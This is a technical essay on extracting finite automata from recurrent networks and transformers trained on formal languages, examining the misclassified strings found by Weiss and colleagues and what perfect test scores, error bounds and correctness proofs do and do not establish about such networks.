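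Without either safeguard, the search returned 27 counterexamples over the 180 runs, compared with about 550 when both were in place. In 11 of the 18 groups it found none, so it accepted L*'s first hypothesis for all 110 networks in those groups. Most runs took well under a second, and the resulting DFAs usually had one or two states. On average, these DFAs agreed with their networks on 54% to 75% of strings, depending on the group. With the safeguards, the lowest group average was 88%.

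The one-state case shows how this can happen. If the network gives the empty string and every one-symbol string the same label, L*'s first hypothesis has a single state. The abstraction starts as a single region, so the search checks the empty string and the one-symbol strings, then stops because the one-symbol strings fall in the region it has already visited. L* has already queried all of these strings, and the hypothesis is correct on them by construction, so the search is certain to return "equivalent".

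Weiss and colleagues conclude that the method needs some safeguard against early acceptance. Their ablation removed both safeguards at once, so it doesn't show how much each contributes.

The 100 random tests alone would almost certainly reject a DFA that agrees with the network on only 75% of strings. But a DFA with 99% agreement passes them 37% of the time, and one with 99.9% agreement passes 90% of the time. Passing therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only disagreement on more than about 3% of such strings. The abstraction search adds further evidence, but nobody has quantified it.

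In a footnote, Weiss and colleagues say that reaching equivalence generally indicates "strong similarity" between the DFA and the network. That is a fair reading, but a network strongly similar to the DFA can still make errors as rare as those in the 2018 networks. If a network erred on one string in 4,000, the target's DFA would pass the 100 random tests about 98% of the time. The real chance of catching these errors is even lower, because the test strings have at most ten symbols, and 20 of the 21 errors were on strings of 50 or more.

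## Networks trained only on valid strings

The networks for email addresses, parentheses and random automata all learned from strings labelled valid or invalid. A recurrent *language model* learns from valid strings alone. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next symbol and to an end marker, which signals that the string is complete. It doesn't label strings, so someone has to choose a rule for turning its probabilities into "accept" or "reject", and that rule affects which strings count as errors.

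### From probabilities to an acceptor

In the extended version, Weiss and colleagues choose a threshold *t*. The network accepts a string if it gives every symbol, and then the end marker, a probability of at least *t* given the symbols before it. If any symbol's probability falls below *t*, the program moves to an artificial rejecting state and stays there. For a GRU or LSTM, this state can be a vector filled with 2s, because some entries of an actual state vector always lie between −1 and 1. L* can then query the result like any other RNN-acceptor.

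Take the language aⁿbⁿ, one or more a's followed by the same number of b's, and suppose that a network gives these probabilities (the numbers are invented):

| String | 1st symbol | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | End marker | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `aab` (invalid) | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.40 | – | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| `aabb` (valid) | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.40 |

Only the lowest number in each row matters. With *t* = 0.1, the network correctly accepts `aabb` and rejects `aab`. With *t* = 0.01, the same network also accepts `aab`, which is a false acceptance. With *t* = 0.5, it rejects both, so it wrongly rejects the valid string `aabb`.

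*RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory* (Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) defines the accepted set in the same way. It applies the threshold to each symbol because the probability of a whole string must approach zero as strings get longer. In the example, the invalid `aab` has a probability of about 1.2%. If the same probabilities continued, the valid string of 20 a's and 20 b's would have a probability of about five in a million, so no threshold on whole strings could accept it and reject `aab`.

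Hewitt and colleagues also point out that one network generates different languages at different thresholds. If the threshold is low enough, the network accepts every string, because the usual output layer never gives a symbol a probability of exactly zero. By their definition, a network generates a language if at least one threshold yields exactly that language. An error at one threshold therefore doesn't prove that the network fails to generate the language.

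### An LSTM for aⁿbⁿ

Weiss and colleagues trained a two-layer LSTM with a hidden size of 50 on 5,000 strings from aⁿbⁿ, some of them repeated, and set *t* to 0.1. No DFA recognises this language, but L* produced DFAs that were correct up to larger and larger *n*. It had reached *n* = 20 when the 400-second limit expired. A DFA that is correct up to *n* = 20 needs 42 states: 21 to count the a's, 20 to count the b's still missing, and a dead state.

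They report no error in this network. However, the extraction only followed the network over lengths shorter than the training average of 50 (*n* = 25).

L* took 46, 54 and 63 seconds to build its last three hypotheses, and had spent another 53 seconds on the next one when time ran out. Finding each counterexample took less than 5 seconds. L* can evidently be this slow even when the network's answers fit the target, so the timeout on the LSTM for a single kind of bracket is weaker evidence of errors than it seemed.

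### A GRU for three kinds of bracket

The second target has nine symbols: round, square and curly brackets and the letters a, b and c. A string is valid if its brackets are balanced and properly nested. The letters can go anywhere. For example, `{}a(b[])c` is valid but `([)]` is not.

Weiss and colleagues trained a two-layer GRU with a hidden size of 50 on 50,000 valid strings of lengths 1 to 100, again with repeats. Its cross-entropy was about 1.7 on the training, validation and test data. *Cross-entropy* is the average negative logarithm of the probability a model gave to the actual next symbol. Even a perfect model can't reach zero here, because several continuations are valid at every point. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual for neural networks, 1.7 corresponds to choosing among about 5.5 equally likely symbols.

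This network was measured only by its loss, so it had no perfect test accuracy for an error to contradict. The loss barely changes with the kind of mistake that matters here. Giving a wrong bracket 1% of the probability at every step would raise the cross-entropy by only 0.01. But Weiss and colleagues set the threshold *t* to 0.01 for this network, so 1% is enough for the wrong bracket to be accepted.

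The threshold could not have been raised very far. After any non-empty beginning of a valid string, seven continuations are allowed: three opening brackets, three letters, and either one closing bracket or the end marker. At least one of the seven must have a probability of 1/7 or less, so any threshold above 1/7 (about 0.14) makes the network reject some valid string.

### From 26 states to 47

The extraction went well at first. The search found counterexamples such as `()`, `{}`, `(())` and `({})`, which added one new nesting after another to L*'s hypotheses. After 128 seconds L* proposed its 24th hypothesis, a DFA with 26 states. This DFA handled many nestings up to depth 3, but not all of them. For example, it accepted `{([])}()` but not yet `({()})`. It also rejected the empty string, because the GRU does. The training strings all had at least one character, so the GRU was never trained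 on an end marker in first position. Rejecting the empty string is an error only if the target language is meant to include it.

The search refuted this DFA with `[([])]`, a balanced string that the GRU correctly accepts. The next hypothesis had 47 states. A DFA for every nesting up to depth 3 needs only 42: one for each of the 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 possible sequences of open brackets, a dead state, and a separate start state because of the empty string. The extra states don't prove an error, since some could have represented deeper nesting, but they were a reason to check. Weiss and colleagues traced one of the shortest paths to a new accepting state, which gave the string `[([a]])`. The GRU also accepted this string, although its last two brackets are in the wrong order.

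The nesting in `[([a]])` fails at the sixth symbol. The string opens `[`, `(` and `[`, and the first `]` closes the innermost bracket. The next closing bracket must then be `)`, but the sixth symbol is another `]`. Swapping the last two symbols gives the balanced string `[([a])]`.

A person found the misclassified string `[([a]])` by reading the DFA that L* built after an earlier counterexample. The string was not itself a counterexample. The GRU had classified the earlier counterexample correctly, but it gave irregular answers while L* was filling its table afterward. In the new DFA, reading a letter after `[([` leads to a different state, although a letter should not change the state. As with the items in the list network, L* makes such a distinction only after the network gives at least one wrong answer.

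Of the 32 counterexamples that Weiss and colleagues list for this run, one is a network error: `(([[])]]`, which the GRU accepts. (Their note calls it the 30th counterexample, but it is 31st in the list, and the 30th, `(([{}]))`, is balanced. They may have left out the early counterexample `[}`, which the GRU correctly rejects.)

The two errors don't point to a simple wrong rule. In `[([a]])` each kind of bracket is balanced on its own, so a network that counted each kind separately would accept it. But that network would reject `(([[])]]`, which has two opening round brackets and only one closing one. A network that counted all brackets together would accept both strings, but it would also accept `[}`.

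Weiss and colleagues conclude that the GRU overfitted to its training data. Its losses on training and test data are about equal, which doesn't suggest overfitting, but they are too coarse a measure to rule it out. The GRU was probably large enough. Hewitt and colleagues prove that a simple RNN with 50 units can generate strings with three kinds of bracket nested five deep, and that an LSTM with 50 units can reach a depth of ten. However, their proof doesn't cover GRUs, and training may not find weights that are known to exist.

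Weiss and colleagues report that `[([a]])` passes at *t* = 0.01, but not what probability the GRU gave to the second `]`. If that probability was just over 1%, raising the threshold to 0.02 would remove this error, possibly without rejecting many more valid strings. If it was 10%, hardly any usable threshold would remove it.

### Counterexamples from the network's own samples

A language model can also generate strings by repeatedly drawing a symbol from its probabilities and feeding it back in until it draws the end marker. Uniformly drawn strings are rarely balanced, but strings generated this way usually are, so they look like a good source of counterexamples. Weiss and colleagues tried this on the same GRU, using only these strings to answer the equivalence queries.

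With samples of up to 100 symbols, Weiss and colleagues found the first counterexample in under a second. It had 57 symbols and was nested four deep, and L* was still processing it when the 400-second limit ran out, so L* never made a second equivalence query. A counterexample this long slows L* down, and they suspect that it also exposed L* to many of the GRU's irregularities before L* had learned the simple nestings.

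Weiss and colleagues then limited the samples to ten symbols. L* processed 23 counterexamples, but its automata were less regular than those from the abstraction search. The last one, for example, accepts `]]]}`, which the GRU rejects. This error therefore comes from the extraction, and a suitable counterexample would have corrected it. They checked other strings that this automaton misclassifies, and the GRU classifies those correctly too.

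The GRU classifies all 23 counterexamples correctly. It accepts 20, all balanced, and rejects three: `ab(){c}[(c`, `b[[][[]{}]` and `(c)ca[{[]}`. Each of the three is ten symbols long and has at least one open bracket, so the length limit probably cut them off. The network's own samples seem to be a poor way to find its false acceptances. To produce `[([a]])`, the sampler would have to draw seven particular symbols in a row, including a bracket that the GRU may have given a probability of only about 1%.

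In *Synthesizing Context-free Grammars from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Yellin and Weiss (2021) used the same threshold construction on small LSTMs for 15 languages, mostly variants of balanced brackets. They also found that samples drawn from the network could be very long, so they drew them only when the abstraction search had accepted a hypothesis too early and a finer initial split had not helped. To recover the target's grammar despite the network's errors, they discarded any pattern that appeared only once in the sequence of DFAs. They recovered the correct grammar for 10 of the 15 languages.

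One of the failures may involve false rejections, whereas `25.net`, `aca11` and `[([a]])` are all false acceptances. The language in that case allows the letter d anywhere, but all the extracted DFAs required a d between brackets. If the LSTM required it too, it was rejecting valid strings. Yellin and Weiss attribute the requirement to noise in the network, but they don't print a string on which they checked it.

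### Transformers that never saw an invalid string

In *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, Rik Adriaensen and Jaron Maene directly tested what happens when the invalid strings are left out. They trained small one-layer transformers on seven regular languages over {0, 1}, three times each, to name the target automaton's state after every prefix of a string. To represent these answers, they extracted *Moore machines*, which are DFAs whose states can carry any label instead of just "accept" or "reject". They ran the abstraction search on the transformer's activations just before the output layer, with a limit of 30 seconds.

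The training strings had 32 symbols and the test strings had 100. When the training data included invalid strings, the extraction returned the target's machine in 19 of 21 runs. These included two of the three runs for parity (an odd number of 1s), although the parity transformers were right at only 46% of the last ten positions in the test strings and made their first mistake after about 17 symbols on average. The search evidently accepted the target's machine for at least one transformer whose behavior differed from that machine's on longer strings.

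Another row of their results combines a perfect score with errors. The language is balanced brackets with a nesting depth of at most 2, with 0 and 1 as the brackets. The transformers' reported accuracy is 1.000, but on average they were error-free only up to a length of about 45. Both figures can be true because the accuracy covers only the last ten positions. By then most test strings have probably broken a rule and entered the dead state, where the right answer no longer changes. The extraction again returned the target's machine in all three runs. Adriaensen and Maene don't comment on the gap between the two figures.

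They then repeated the training with valid strings only. Three of the languages have no dead state, and the results for those stayed about the same. The other four went badly:

| Language | Accuracy of transformer | Agreement of extracted machine with transformer |
|---|---|---|
| strings that start with 1 | 0.417 | 1.000 |
| only 1s | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| `01` repeated | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| balanced, depth at most 2 | 0.000 | 0.621 |

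For the first three, the extraction found the target's machine without its dead state. For the language of only 1s, that leaves a single accepting state, so the machine accepts every string. The paper also lists the target as the result of two runs for `01` repeated. That can't be right, because the target's machine would then agree with a transformer that is always wrong.

A transformer in this setup gets a label for every prefix of every training string. If the target has no dead state, any short string can be the beginning of a valid one, so the training data includes invalid strings as prefixes. A string that has entered a dead state can't be the beginning of a valid string, so it never appears in the training data. According to Adriaensen and Maene, the transformers that had learned these three wrong languages still accepted every example in their training data. They would probably have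 scored perfectly on a test set of valid strings.

This result doesn't carry over directly to the GRU for three kinds of bracket, although it too never saw an invalid string. A language model's probabilities add up to 1, so when training raises the probability of the symbols that occur, it lowers that of the others. The threshold construction also adds a dead state outside the network, so the GRU only has to give a wrong bracket a probability below 1% once for the program to reject everything that follows.

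### Sequence accuracy

Adriaensen and Maene base their objection to *sequence accuracy*, a common measure for networks that predict which symbols may come next, on the same difference. This measure counts a string as accepted if the network marks each of its symbols as allowed and then allows the string to end. Once the network marks one symbol in the string as not allowed, its later predictions do not affect the result.

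A machine with two states, left and right, can score perfectly on sequence accuracy for the language of repeated `01`. Reading 0 always puts it in the right state, and reading 1 always puts it in the left state. It starts in the left state, which is the accepting state and allows a 0 or the end of the string. The right state allows only a 1. The machine rejects the string `1`, for example, because 1 is not allowed at the start. But it has no dead state, so reading `1` leaves it in the left state, and it accepts `1` if the final state decides.

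Adriaensen and Maene conclude that a network can reach perfect sequence accuracy even if it has learned the wrong language. They argue this from the definitions and don't present a transformer that does this. One could reply that such a network has learned the right language if one reads its answers symbol by symbol, as the threshold construction does. Their criticism applies when someone reports sequence accuracy as evidence that the network can classify whole strings by its final state.

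### A method that asks only about balanced strings

Leaving out invalid strings can also hide errors during extraction. *Extracting Context-Free Grammars from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021) presents a query-learning method that produces grammars, which, unlike DFAs, can describe unlimited nesting. Da Silva and Yovine point out in *Learning of Tree Automata Applied to Neural Language Acceptors* (2026) that this method runs the network only on strings with matching brackets and records "reject" for all others. It therefore can't detect that a network accepts an unbalanced string.

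da Silva and Yovine lifted this restriction and tried the result on a transformer that Molinolo De Ferrari (2024), in *Exploring Attention Patterns and Neural Activations in Transformer Architectures for Sequence Classification*, had trained to recognise balanced brackets of one kind. This transformer had seen both balanced and unbalanced strings in training. It uses bidirectional masking, which lets each position draw on the symbols before and after it, and Molinolo De Ferrari reports that transformers of this type reached perfect accuracy.

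With the restriction, the extracted grammar had two rules and described exactly the balanced strings. In a side check on the unbalanced strings that the method would have skipped, the transformer accepted in 33 of 78 queries. Without the restriction, the method made 12,001 queries about unbalanced strings, and the transformer accepted in 9,535 of them. The string had an extra closing bracket in 4,464 of those cases and an extra opening bracket in 5,071.

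Da Silva and Yovine stress that these counts are not error rates, because the learner chooses its queries based on earlier answers. The counts may also include the same string more than once, since the method represents strings as trees and several trees can stand for the same unbalanced string. But even one accepted unbalanced string is an error. A fault in the program is an unlikely explanation, because 15 exact grammars used as a control accepted none of the unbalanced strings in 24,228 queries.

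It is unclear how far this contradicts a perfect score, because da Silva and Yovine give no test accuracy for this transformer and print none of the strings it wrongly accepted. The errors could be on strings like those in its test data or on much shorter ones. They also tried a counterpart with causal masking, where each position can draw only on earlier symbols. It rejected every non-empty string in their sample, so there were no false acceptances to find.

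## What the cases share and what a perfect score establishes

Weiss and colleagues print misclassified strings for four networks in the 2018 paper and add a fifth, the GRU for three kinds of bracket, in the extended version. The last column of this table gives the number of non-empty strings up to the length of the shortest printed error.

| Network | Symbols | Training strings | Reported accuracy | Shortest printed error | Strings up to that length |
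|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists, GRU | 8 | 20,000 | 100% on training set and on 2,000 test strings | `[0,F`, `[S,,` and `[[,]` (4) | 4,680 |
| Ordered digits, LSTM | 31 | 20,000 | 100% on training set and on 2,000 test strings | `aca11`, `blw11` and `pgl11` (5) | 29.6 million |
| Email addresses, LSTM | 38 | 40,000 | 100% on training set and on 2,000 test strings | `25.net` and `5x.nem` (6) | 3.1 billion |
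| Three kinds of bracket, GRU | 9 | 50,000, all valid | none, only a loss of about 1.7 | `[([a]])` (7) | 5.4 million |
| One kind of bracket, GRU | 28 | 44,697 | 100% on training set | 8 opening, `v`, 1 opening, 8 closing (18) | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |
| One kind of bracket, LSTM | 28 | 44,816 | 100% on training set | none | – |
| Tomita grammars, seven GRUs (2018) | 2 | 613 to 3,511 | 100% on training set, 99.94% or 100% held-out | none | – |
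| Random automata, 54 networks (2018) | 3 or 5 | 16,092 where stated | 100% on training set, at least 99.9% held-out | none | – |

### Nineteen false acceptances

The five tables and notes contain 19 strings that a network certainly got wrong. All 19 are false acceptances, and 18 have ten symbols or fewer.

These two facts are connected because very few short strings are valid. No string of six or fewer symbols is a valid email address. Of the 29.6 million digit strings with up to five symbols, only `12345` is valid. Of the 4,680 list strings with up to four tokens, only `[]` and the five one-item lists are valid. At these lengths a network has almost no valid strings to reject wrongly, so nearly any error has to be a false acceptance. The abstraction search also explores short strings first and stops at the first disagreement, so it tends to find short errors.

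Results from the networks for random automata suggest that misclassified strings are not usually short. Of the 21 random strings these networks are known to have misclassified, 20 had at least 50 symbols, although a quarter of the strings tested had only 10.

False rejections are also harder for L* to find. One can appear as a counterexample only if the hypothesis accepts a valid string that the network rejects, so L* must already have learned some of the target's structure. In the email run it never did, and every string in that table except the supplied address is invalid. The parentheses runs are better evidence because the search produced 15 valid nested strings and the networks accepted them all. Two results elsewhere hint at false rejections. The GRU for three kinds of bracket rejects the empty string, and one of Yellin and Weiss's LSTMs seemed to require an optional letter.

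For most of the targets with printed errors, few random strings are valid. At most one uniformly random string in five million is an email address, and about one in 8,000 digit strings of length 28 is valid. For balanced parentheses, only nested strings are rare. When valid strings are this rare, the trainers have to construct them. They then need invalid strings that resemble the valid ones, or the network could pass by learning something trivial. Weiss and colleagues got these by altering valid strings, at least for email addresses and parentheses.

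The errors may come from a gap in the data. Altered strings stay close to valid ones, while most of the uniform strings in the held-out check are far from them. A string like `25.net` is too short to be a likely alteration and too orderly to be a likely random draw, so neither kind of data constrains the network on such strings. If so, retraining the email network with a few thousand extra invalid strings of up to eight symbols should remove most of these errors, though nobody seems to have tried this.

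The list network fits this less well because most of its errors are only one or two edits away from a valid list. For that network, the gap would have to be a lack of short examples.

Networks can make errors without mutated training data. At least 22 of the 54 networks for random automata make some, and Weiss and colleagues describe mutation only for languages whose valid strings random sampling was unlikely to find. They printed no misclassified strings from those 54 networks, so the pattern in the printed strings may be partly due to which languages they chose to examine in detail.

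### Checking every short string

Calling any of these strings an error requires the target's definition. Anyone who has the definition can also write a short program that labels strings correctly, then compare its labels with the network's on every string up to some length. This finds every error up to that length or proves that there are none.

The cost is modest. A program can store the state vector after each prefix and extend it by one symbol at a time, so that each new string costs only one step of the network. One step of a two-layer LSTM with 100 units per layer takes about 120,000 multiplications. At an assumed 10¹² multiplications per second, which is well within the reach of a GPU, the check takes this long:

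- under a second for all list strings of up to four tokens, and for all strings of up to seven symbols over three kinds of bracket
- about four seconds for all digit strings of up to five symbols
- about six minutes for all strings of up to six symbols over the email alphabet, if that LSTM also has two layers
- about 80 billion years for all strings of up to 18 symbols over the parentheses alphabet

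Small networks rarely use a GPU that efficiently. But even at a hundredth of that speed, the digits check would take about six minutes. L* and the abstraction search took 95 seconds to reach `aca11`.

L* was not needed to show that the digits and list networks make errors. An exhaustive check would have found more of them, including the list ending in a comma and a closing bracket, which the L* search could not return. For the email network, the L* search was much faster than an exhaustive check would have been, and it found its first error after about four and a half seconds.

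The same check would have helped with the 2018 network for Tomita grammar 6, which scored 99.94% on a held-out set with strings of up to 28 symbols. There are 537 million binary strings of up to that length. Running the network on all of them would take less than a minute at the assumed speed and would be certain to find the 0.06% of held-out strings that the network misclassified.

A full check of the parentheses GRU is infeasible, but a partial one is possible. Because the target treats all letters alike, one can test only strings made of the two brackets and a single letter. There are 581 million such strings up to length 18, and testing them takes 13 seconds. With `v` as the letter, they include the known error. Repeating the test for all 26 letters takes about six minutes. This check would miss any error that requires two different letters, and it requires knowing beforehand that the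 letters are interchangeable. The search by Weiss and colleagues found the same string without relying on this.

Exhaustive checking also cannot cover long strings. There are about 7 × 10²³ strings of length 50 over three letters, and the networks for random automata made most of their known errors at that length.

### What 2,000 clean tests establish

A perfect test score can bear on three questions: whether the network misclassifies any string, how often it errs on strings drawn the same way as the test strings, and how often it will err on the strings it receives in use.

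A single confirmed error shows that a network makes errors, but not how often it makes them. The chance of drawing `25.net` uniformly at random from strings six symbols long is one in three billion, and the number of errors in a table of counterexamples depends on which strings the search reached before it ran out of time.

For the rate under the test distribution, there is a simple bound. Suppose the network errs on a share *e* of the strings that the test generator produces. The chance that *n* independent tests all come out right is then

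(1 − *e*)ⁿ.

If *e* is large, a perfect score is unlikely. The usual convention is to rule out any *e* for which the chance of a perfect score, (1 − *e*)ⁿ, is below 5%. Solving (1 − *e*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives the largest *e* not ruled out, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n*.

| Independent tests without an error | Error rate below, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 2,000 | 0.15% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |
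| 2,200,000 | 0.00014% |

So a perfect score on the 2,000 test strings suggests that the email, digits and list networks have an error rate below about 0.15% on strings from the same generator. Only the 1,000 invalid test strings could be falsely accepted, so the bound on the false acceptance rate is higher, at 0.30%.

The training set doesn't tighten the bound, however large the set is. The bound applies only to a network that was fixed before the tests, and training adjusted the network until it got the training strings right.

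A network with an error rate of only 0.15% can still get every string of a certain kind wrong. If such strings make up one in 2,000 of the generator's output, there is a 37% chance that none appears among 2,000 tests. Strings that the generator never produces can't affect the score. This is how a network could score perfectly on the digits language and still accept `aca11`.

Applying the test's error bound to actual use requires an extra assumption. If no string is more than *r* times as likely in use as it was in the test, the error rate in use is at most *r* times the rate in the test. With *r* = 10, the bound of 0.15% becomes 1.5%. If people use strings that the generator cannot produce, no finite *r* works, so the test gives no bound.

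Some test strings may also occur in the training set. They are still fair draws from the distribution, so the bound holds, but they give no evidence about how the network handles new strings. The overlap could be large for languages over two symbols, which have few short strings.

### Choosing networks because they passed

The bound also assumes that nobody picked the network because of its test score. Suppose a team trains *k* networks, tests them all on the same 2,000 strings and keeps those with a perfect score. Each network with an error rate of *e* gets through with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one gets through can be up to *k* times that. To keep 95% confidence for all *k* together, the bound has to rise to about

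(ln *k* + ln 20) / *n*.

For 2,000 tests this is 0.26% with ten networks and 0.38% with a hundred. The penalty grows slowly, which is reassuring about rates.

A perfect score is weaker evidence that a network makes no errors than that it makes few, because testing removes bad networks much more effectively than slightly flawed ones. In an invented example, ten of 100 networks are error-free and the other 90 have an error rate of 0.1%. All ten error-free networks pass 2,000 tests. Each of the others passes with a probability of 13.5%, so about 12 of them also get a perfect score. More than half of the networks with a perfect score then make errors, even though each of their error rates is well within the bound. If none of the 100 had been error-free, every network that passed would make errors.

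The 99.9% threshold in the 2018 paper was a selection of this kind, and Weiss and colleagues don't report how many networks it ruled out. A network that barely passed, with ten errors in 10,000 strings, could have an error rate of up to 0.17% on uniform strings. The 2,000 test strings for the email, digits and list networks came from a different distribution, so the uniform check doesn't invalidate the bound. The bound would be invalid if Weiss and colleagues had looked for networks with perfect test scores to use as examples, and they don't report whether they did.

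The extended version tests networks trained on the small regular languages more cleanly, because the strings used to decide when to stop training were separate from the 1,000 test strings. The test strings can therefore support an upper bound on the error rate, which is 0.30% for a network that makes no errors on them.

The remedy is the same everywhere: choose the network first, then draw new strings.

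### How far to trust a sampled score

Weiss and colleagues conclude from the email network that one should read evidence from test sets with "extreme caution". This is hard to dispute if the question is which language a network has learned. The best reply is that a test score only estimates an error rate and was never evidence about the language learned. The counterexample tables don't show that this estimate was wrong for the email network. If the network's error rate on the generator's strings was below 0.15%, it was as accurate on those strings as its score indicated.

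Sampling can also be justified more formally. Mayr and Yovine (2018), in *Regular Inference on Artificial Neural Networks*, proposed a probabilistic algorithm for extracting a DFA from a network, and Mayr (2019) extended it in a master's thesis, *Regular Inference over Recurrent Neural Networks*. The extracted DFA is *probably approximately correct*, meaning that with high probability it disagrees with the network on only a small share of strings from the sampling distribution. Muškardin used this method for comparison on the Tomita networks. The algorithm only needs to run the network, while the abstraction search needs access to the state vectors.

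This does not contradict what Weiss and colleagues claim, because the guarantee relates the DFA to the network, not to the target language. Mayr agrees that a perfect score on a sample of any size does not show that a network has learned the intended language, and gives this as a reason for extracting an automaton. Mayr also points out that the target may be unknown, which may be the more realistic case. When it is unknown, no one can tell which counterexamples are errors, and approximate agreement between the DFA and the network is about the most one can ask for.

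The dispute is about the distribution that test strings are drawn from. In the extended version, Weiss and colleagues grant that random sampling looks appealing on easy languages, where it took about ten seconds per Tomita grammar. They answer Mayr and Yovine with the example of balanced parentheses, where a hypothesis that is correct only to nesting depth 1 disagrees with a correct network on one in 22,000 uniformly sampled strings of length 7. With a tolerated error rate of one in 1,000 and 99% confidence, the second equivalence query requires about 6,000 tests. The hypothesis has a 76% chance of passing them all, in which case the algorithm would return a DFA that rejects `(())`.

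The guarantee would still be true, because it allows disagreements this rare. The best defence of sampling is that testers can choose the distribution, so someone who cares about nested brackets should sample nested brackets. But choosing a good distribution requires knowing where the network might fail, and the email network's errors were on strings that nobody had thought to generate.

If the target language has a DFA, a standard procedure can compare it with the extracted DFA and either prove the two equivalent or return a string on which they differ. If they are equivalent, the guarantee about the extracted DFA also applies to the network, so the network's error rate is within the tolerated limit, with the stated confidence. If they differ, running the network on the returned string shows whether the network misclassifies it.

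Mayr, Visca and Yovine (2020), in *On-the-fly Black-Box Probably Approximately Correct Checking of Recurrent Neural Networks*, directly learn an approximation of the set of strings that the network accepts but that violate a given property. If the property is "belongs to the target language", these strings are the false acceptances, the only kind of error in the tables of Weiss and colleagues. A non-empty result proves that the network violates the property, while an empty one only limits how likely a violation is.

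The same type of guarantee appears in work on other classifiers. Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025), in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, use random samples to certify that small changes to an input will rarely change a classifier's answer. The number of samples they need doesn't depend on the input's dimension, the number of classes or the learning algorithm. The bound from (1 − *e*)ⁿ likewise doesn't depend on the size of the network or the alphabet. Both guarantees apply only to the distribution that supplied the samples.

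Whether errors outside the expected inputs matter depends on how the network is used. They hardly matter for an artificial language with no users, since no one will ever give the digits network `aca11`. They matter more for the email network, because an email checker is meant to catch typing mistakes, and leaving out the @ is a natural one. They also matter when someone chooses inputs to cause an error, since that person needs only one. And some errors occur on ordinary inputs.

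### 9801 read as 9701

Weiss and colleagues support their warning with an earlier result from Google. In *Minimally Supervised Number Normalization* (2016), Gorman and Sproat trained a network to turn digits into Russian number names, as a speech synthesiser must do before it can read a number aloud. The network took a number between one and a million, with tags for gender and case, and produced a sequence of words. It had four hidden LSTM layers of 256 units, two reading the input forwards and two backwards.

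Gorman and Sproat collected 22 million unique examples by running an existing text-normalisation system on several terabytes of web text, and held out 2.2 million of them as a development set. They also added 240,000 short numbers because the network had handled those badly in early experiments. After a day of training, the label error rate, where each label is a word of the output, was 0% on the development set and below 0.0001 on 240,000 further test tokens. Weiss and colleagues write that the network made no errors on its training set either, but Gorman and Sproat report the 0% only for the development set.

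The only error Gorman and Sproat print is on an ordinary input, 9801 in the plural instrumental. The network produced a phrase with the right grammatical endings, but the phrase means 9701. Gorman and Sproat consider this the worst kind of mistake for speech. A listener would notice a wrong ending and still understand the number, but has no way to notice a wrong digit. They conclude that a very low error rate doesn't make a system usable, because some errors are much less forgivable than others.

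Could chance explain a clean development set followed by errors on a test set nine times smaller? Suppose the error rate was the same in both and *k* errors occurred in total. The chance that all *k* fell into the smaller set is

(240,000 / 2,440,000)ᵏ ≈ 0.098ᵏ.

This probability is about 10% for a single error, which would be unremarkable, but 1% for two and 0.1% for three. Gorman and Sproat don't give a count and note that it varied from run to run, but they refer to "errors" in the plural. So chance alone is an unlikely explanation if the development set was really free of errors.

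The reported 0% error may not have been exactly zero. A label error rate of 0.005% would round to 0% and also fall below 0.0001, so the two figures could describe the same performance, leaving no difference to explain. Weiss and colleagues read the 0% as exact, but the paper doesn't establish whether it is.

If it was exact, a difference between the two sets is a more plausible explanation than selection. Gorman and Sproat tried several architectures and adjusted the training data along the way, but selection has a small effect on a development set this large. Even if they had picked the best of a thousand networks, the formula above would limit the error rate to about 4.5 in a million, or roughly one error in 240,000. The development examples came from a list of unique inputs, whereas the test set consisted of "tokens", which may have followed the frequencies of ordinary text. Ordinary text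 has a much larger share of short numbers, which the network had handled poorly.

A complete check was possible here as well. The printed examples use four tags for gender and number, and Russian has six cases. If these combine freely, there are 24 million possible inputs, about as many as the examples Gorman and Sproat had already collected. The system that had labelled their training data could supply the answers. Those answers would need checking too, since Gorman and Sproat mention that their models revealed several long-standing bugs in hand-written grammars.

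A second experiment, without cases and genders, compared this design with a network that uses *attention*, a mechanism for weighing different parts of the input at each output step. Trained on 28,000 examples, the attention network got all 1,000 test numbers right. By the usual bound, its error rate is below 0.30%. But 56% of the test numbers also occurred in the training data. Only 440 were new, and for new numbers the bound is 0.68%. The same network trained on 9,000 examples also scored 100%, and its training and test data didn't overlap, so this smaller experiment gives stronger evidence about unseen numbers.

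### Proving a network correct on every string

For an infinite language, no number of tests can show that a network has no errors. A proof can, and for a small network it may be short. Take the language 1* from the beginning, and a network whose state is a single number *h* that starts at 1:

- On reading a 1, the new state is tanh(3*h*).
- On reading a 0, the new state is tanh(3*h* − 6).
- The network accepts if *h* is positive at the end.

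The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. Let A be the range from 0.9 to 1 and R the range from −1 to −0.9, one for each state of the target's DFA. If *h* is in A, reading a 1 gives at least tanh(2.7) = 0.991, which is also in A, and reading a 0 gives at most tanh(−3) = −0.995, which is in R. If *h* is in R, reading a 1 gives at most tanh(−2.7) = −0.991, and reading a 0 gives something even closer to −1, so *h* stays in R. The starting value is in A, so *h* stays in A as long as the network has read only 1s, and is in R forever after the first 0. The network is therefore correct on strings of every length. The margins are wide enough that rounding errors make no difference.

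The same argument works for any DFA and any RNN-acceptor, but it needs a region for each DFA state. Every state vector in a region must move to the right region on each symbol and get the right label from the classifier. The regions in the abstraction search don't prove this, because the search takes each region's transitions from a single state vector, and a proof has to cover every vector in the region. In the 2018 paper, Weiss and colleagues leave a real guarantee to future work. Finding and checking suitable regions is hard when the state vector has 200 or 400 numbers.

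A different approach is to train networks small enough to prove things about. In *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021), Nur Lan and three co-authors chose networks by adding the length of the network's description to the length of the data when encoded using the network. They preferred a more complicated network only if its better predictions shortened the encoded data by more than its description grew. For languages such as aⁿbⁿ, the resulting networks were so small that the researchers could follow the computation by hand and prove it correct for every *n*.

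Such a proof assumes exact arithmetic. A network that counts a's by adding 1 to a state value works for all *n* in theory, but in the common 32-bit floating-point format the count stops at 16,777,216, because adding 1 to that number doesn't change it.

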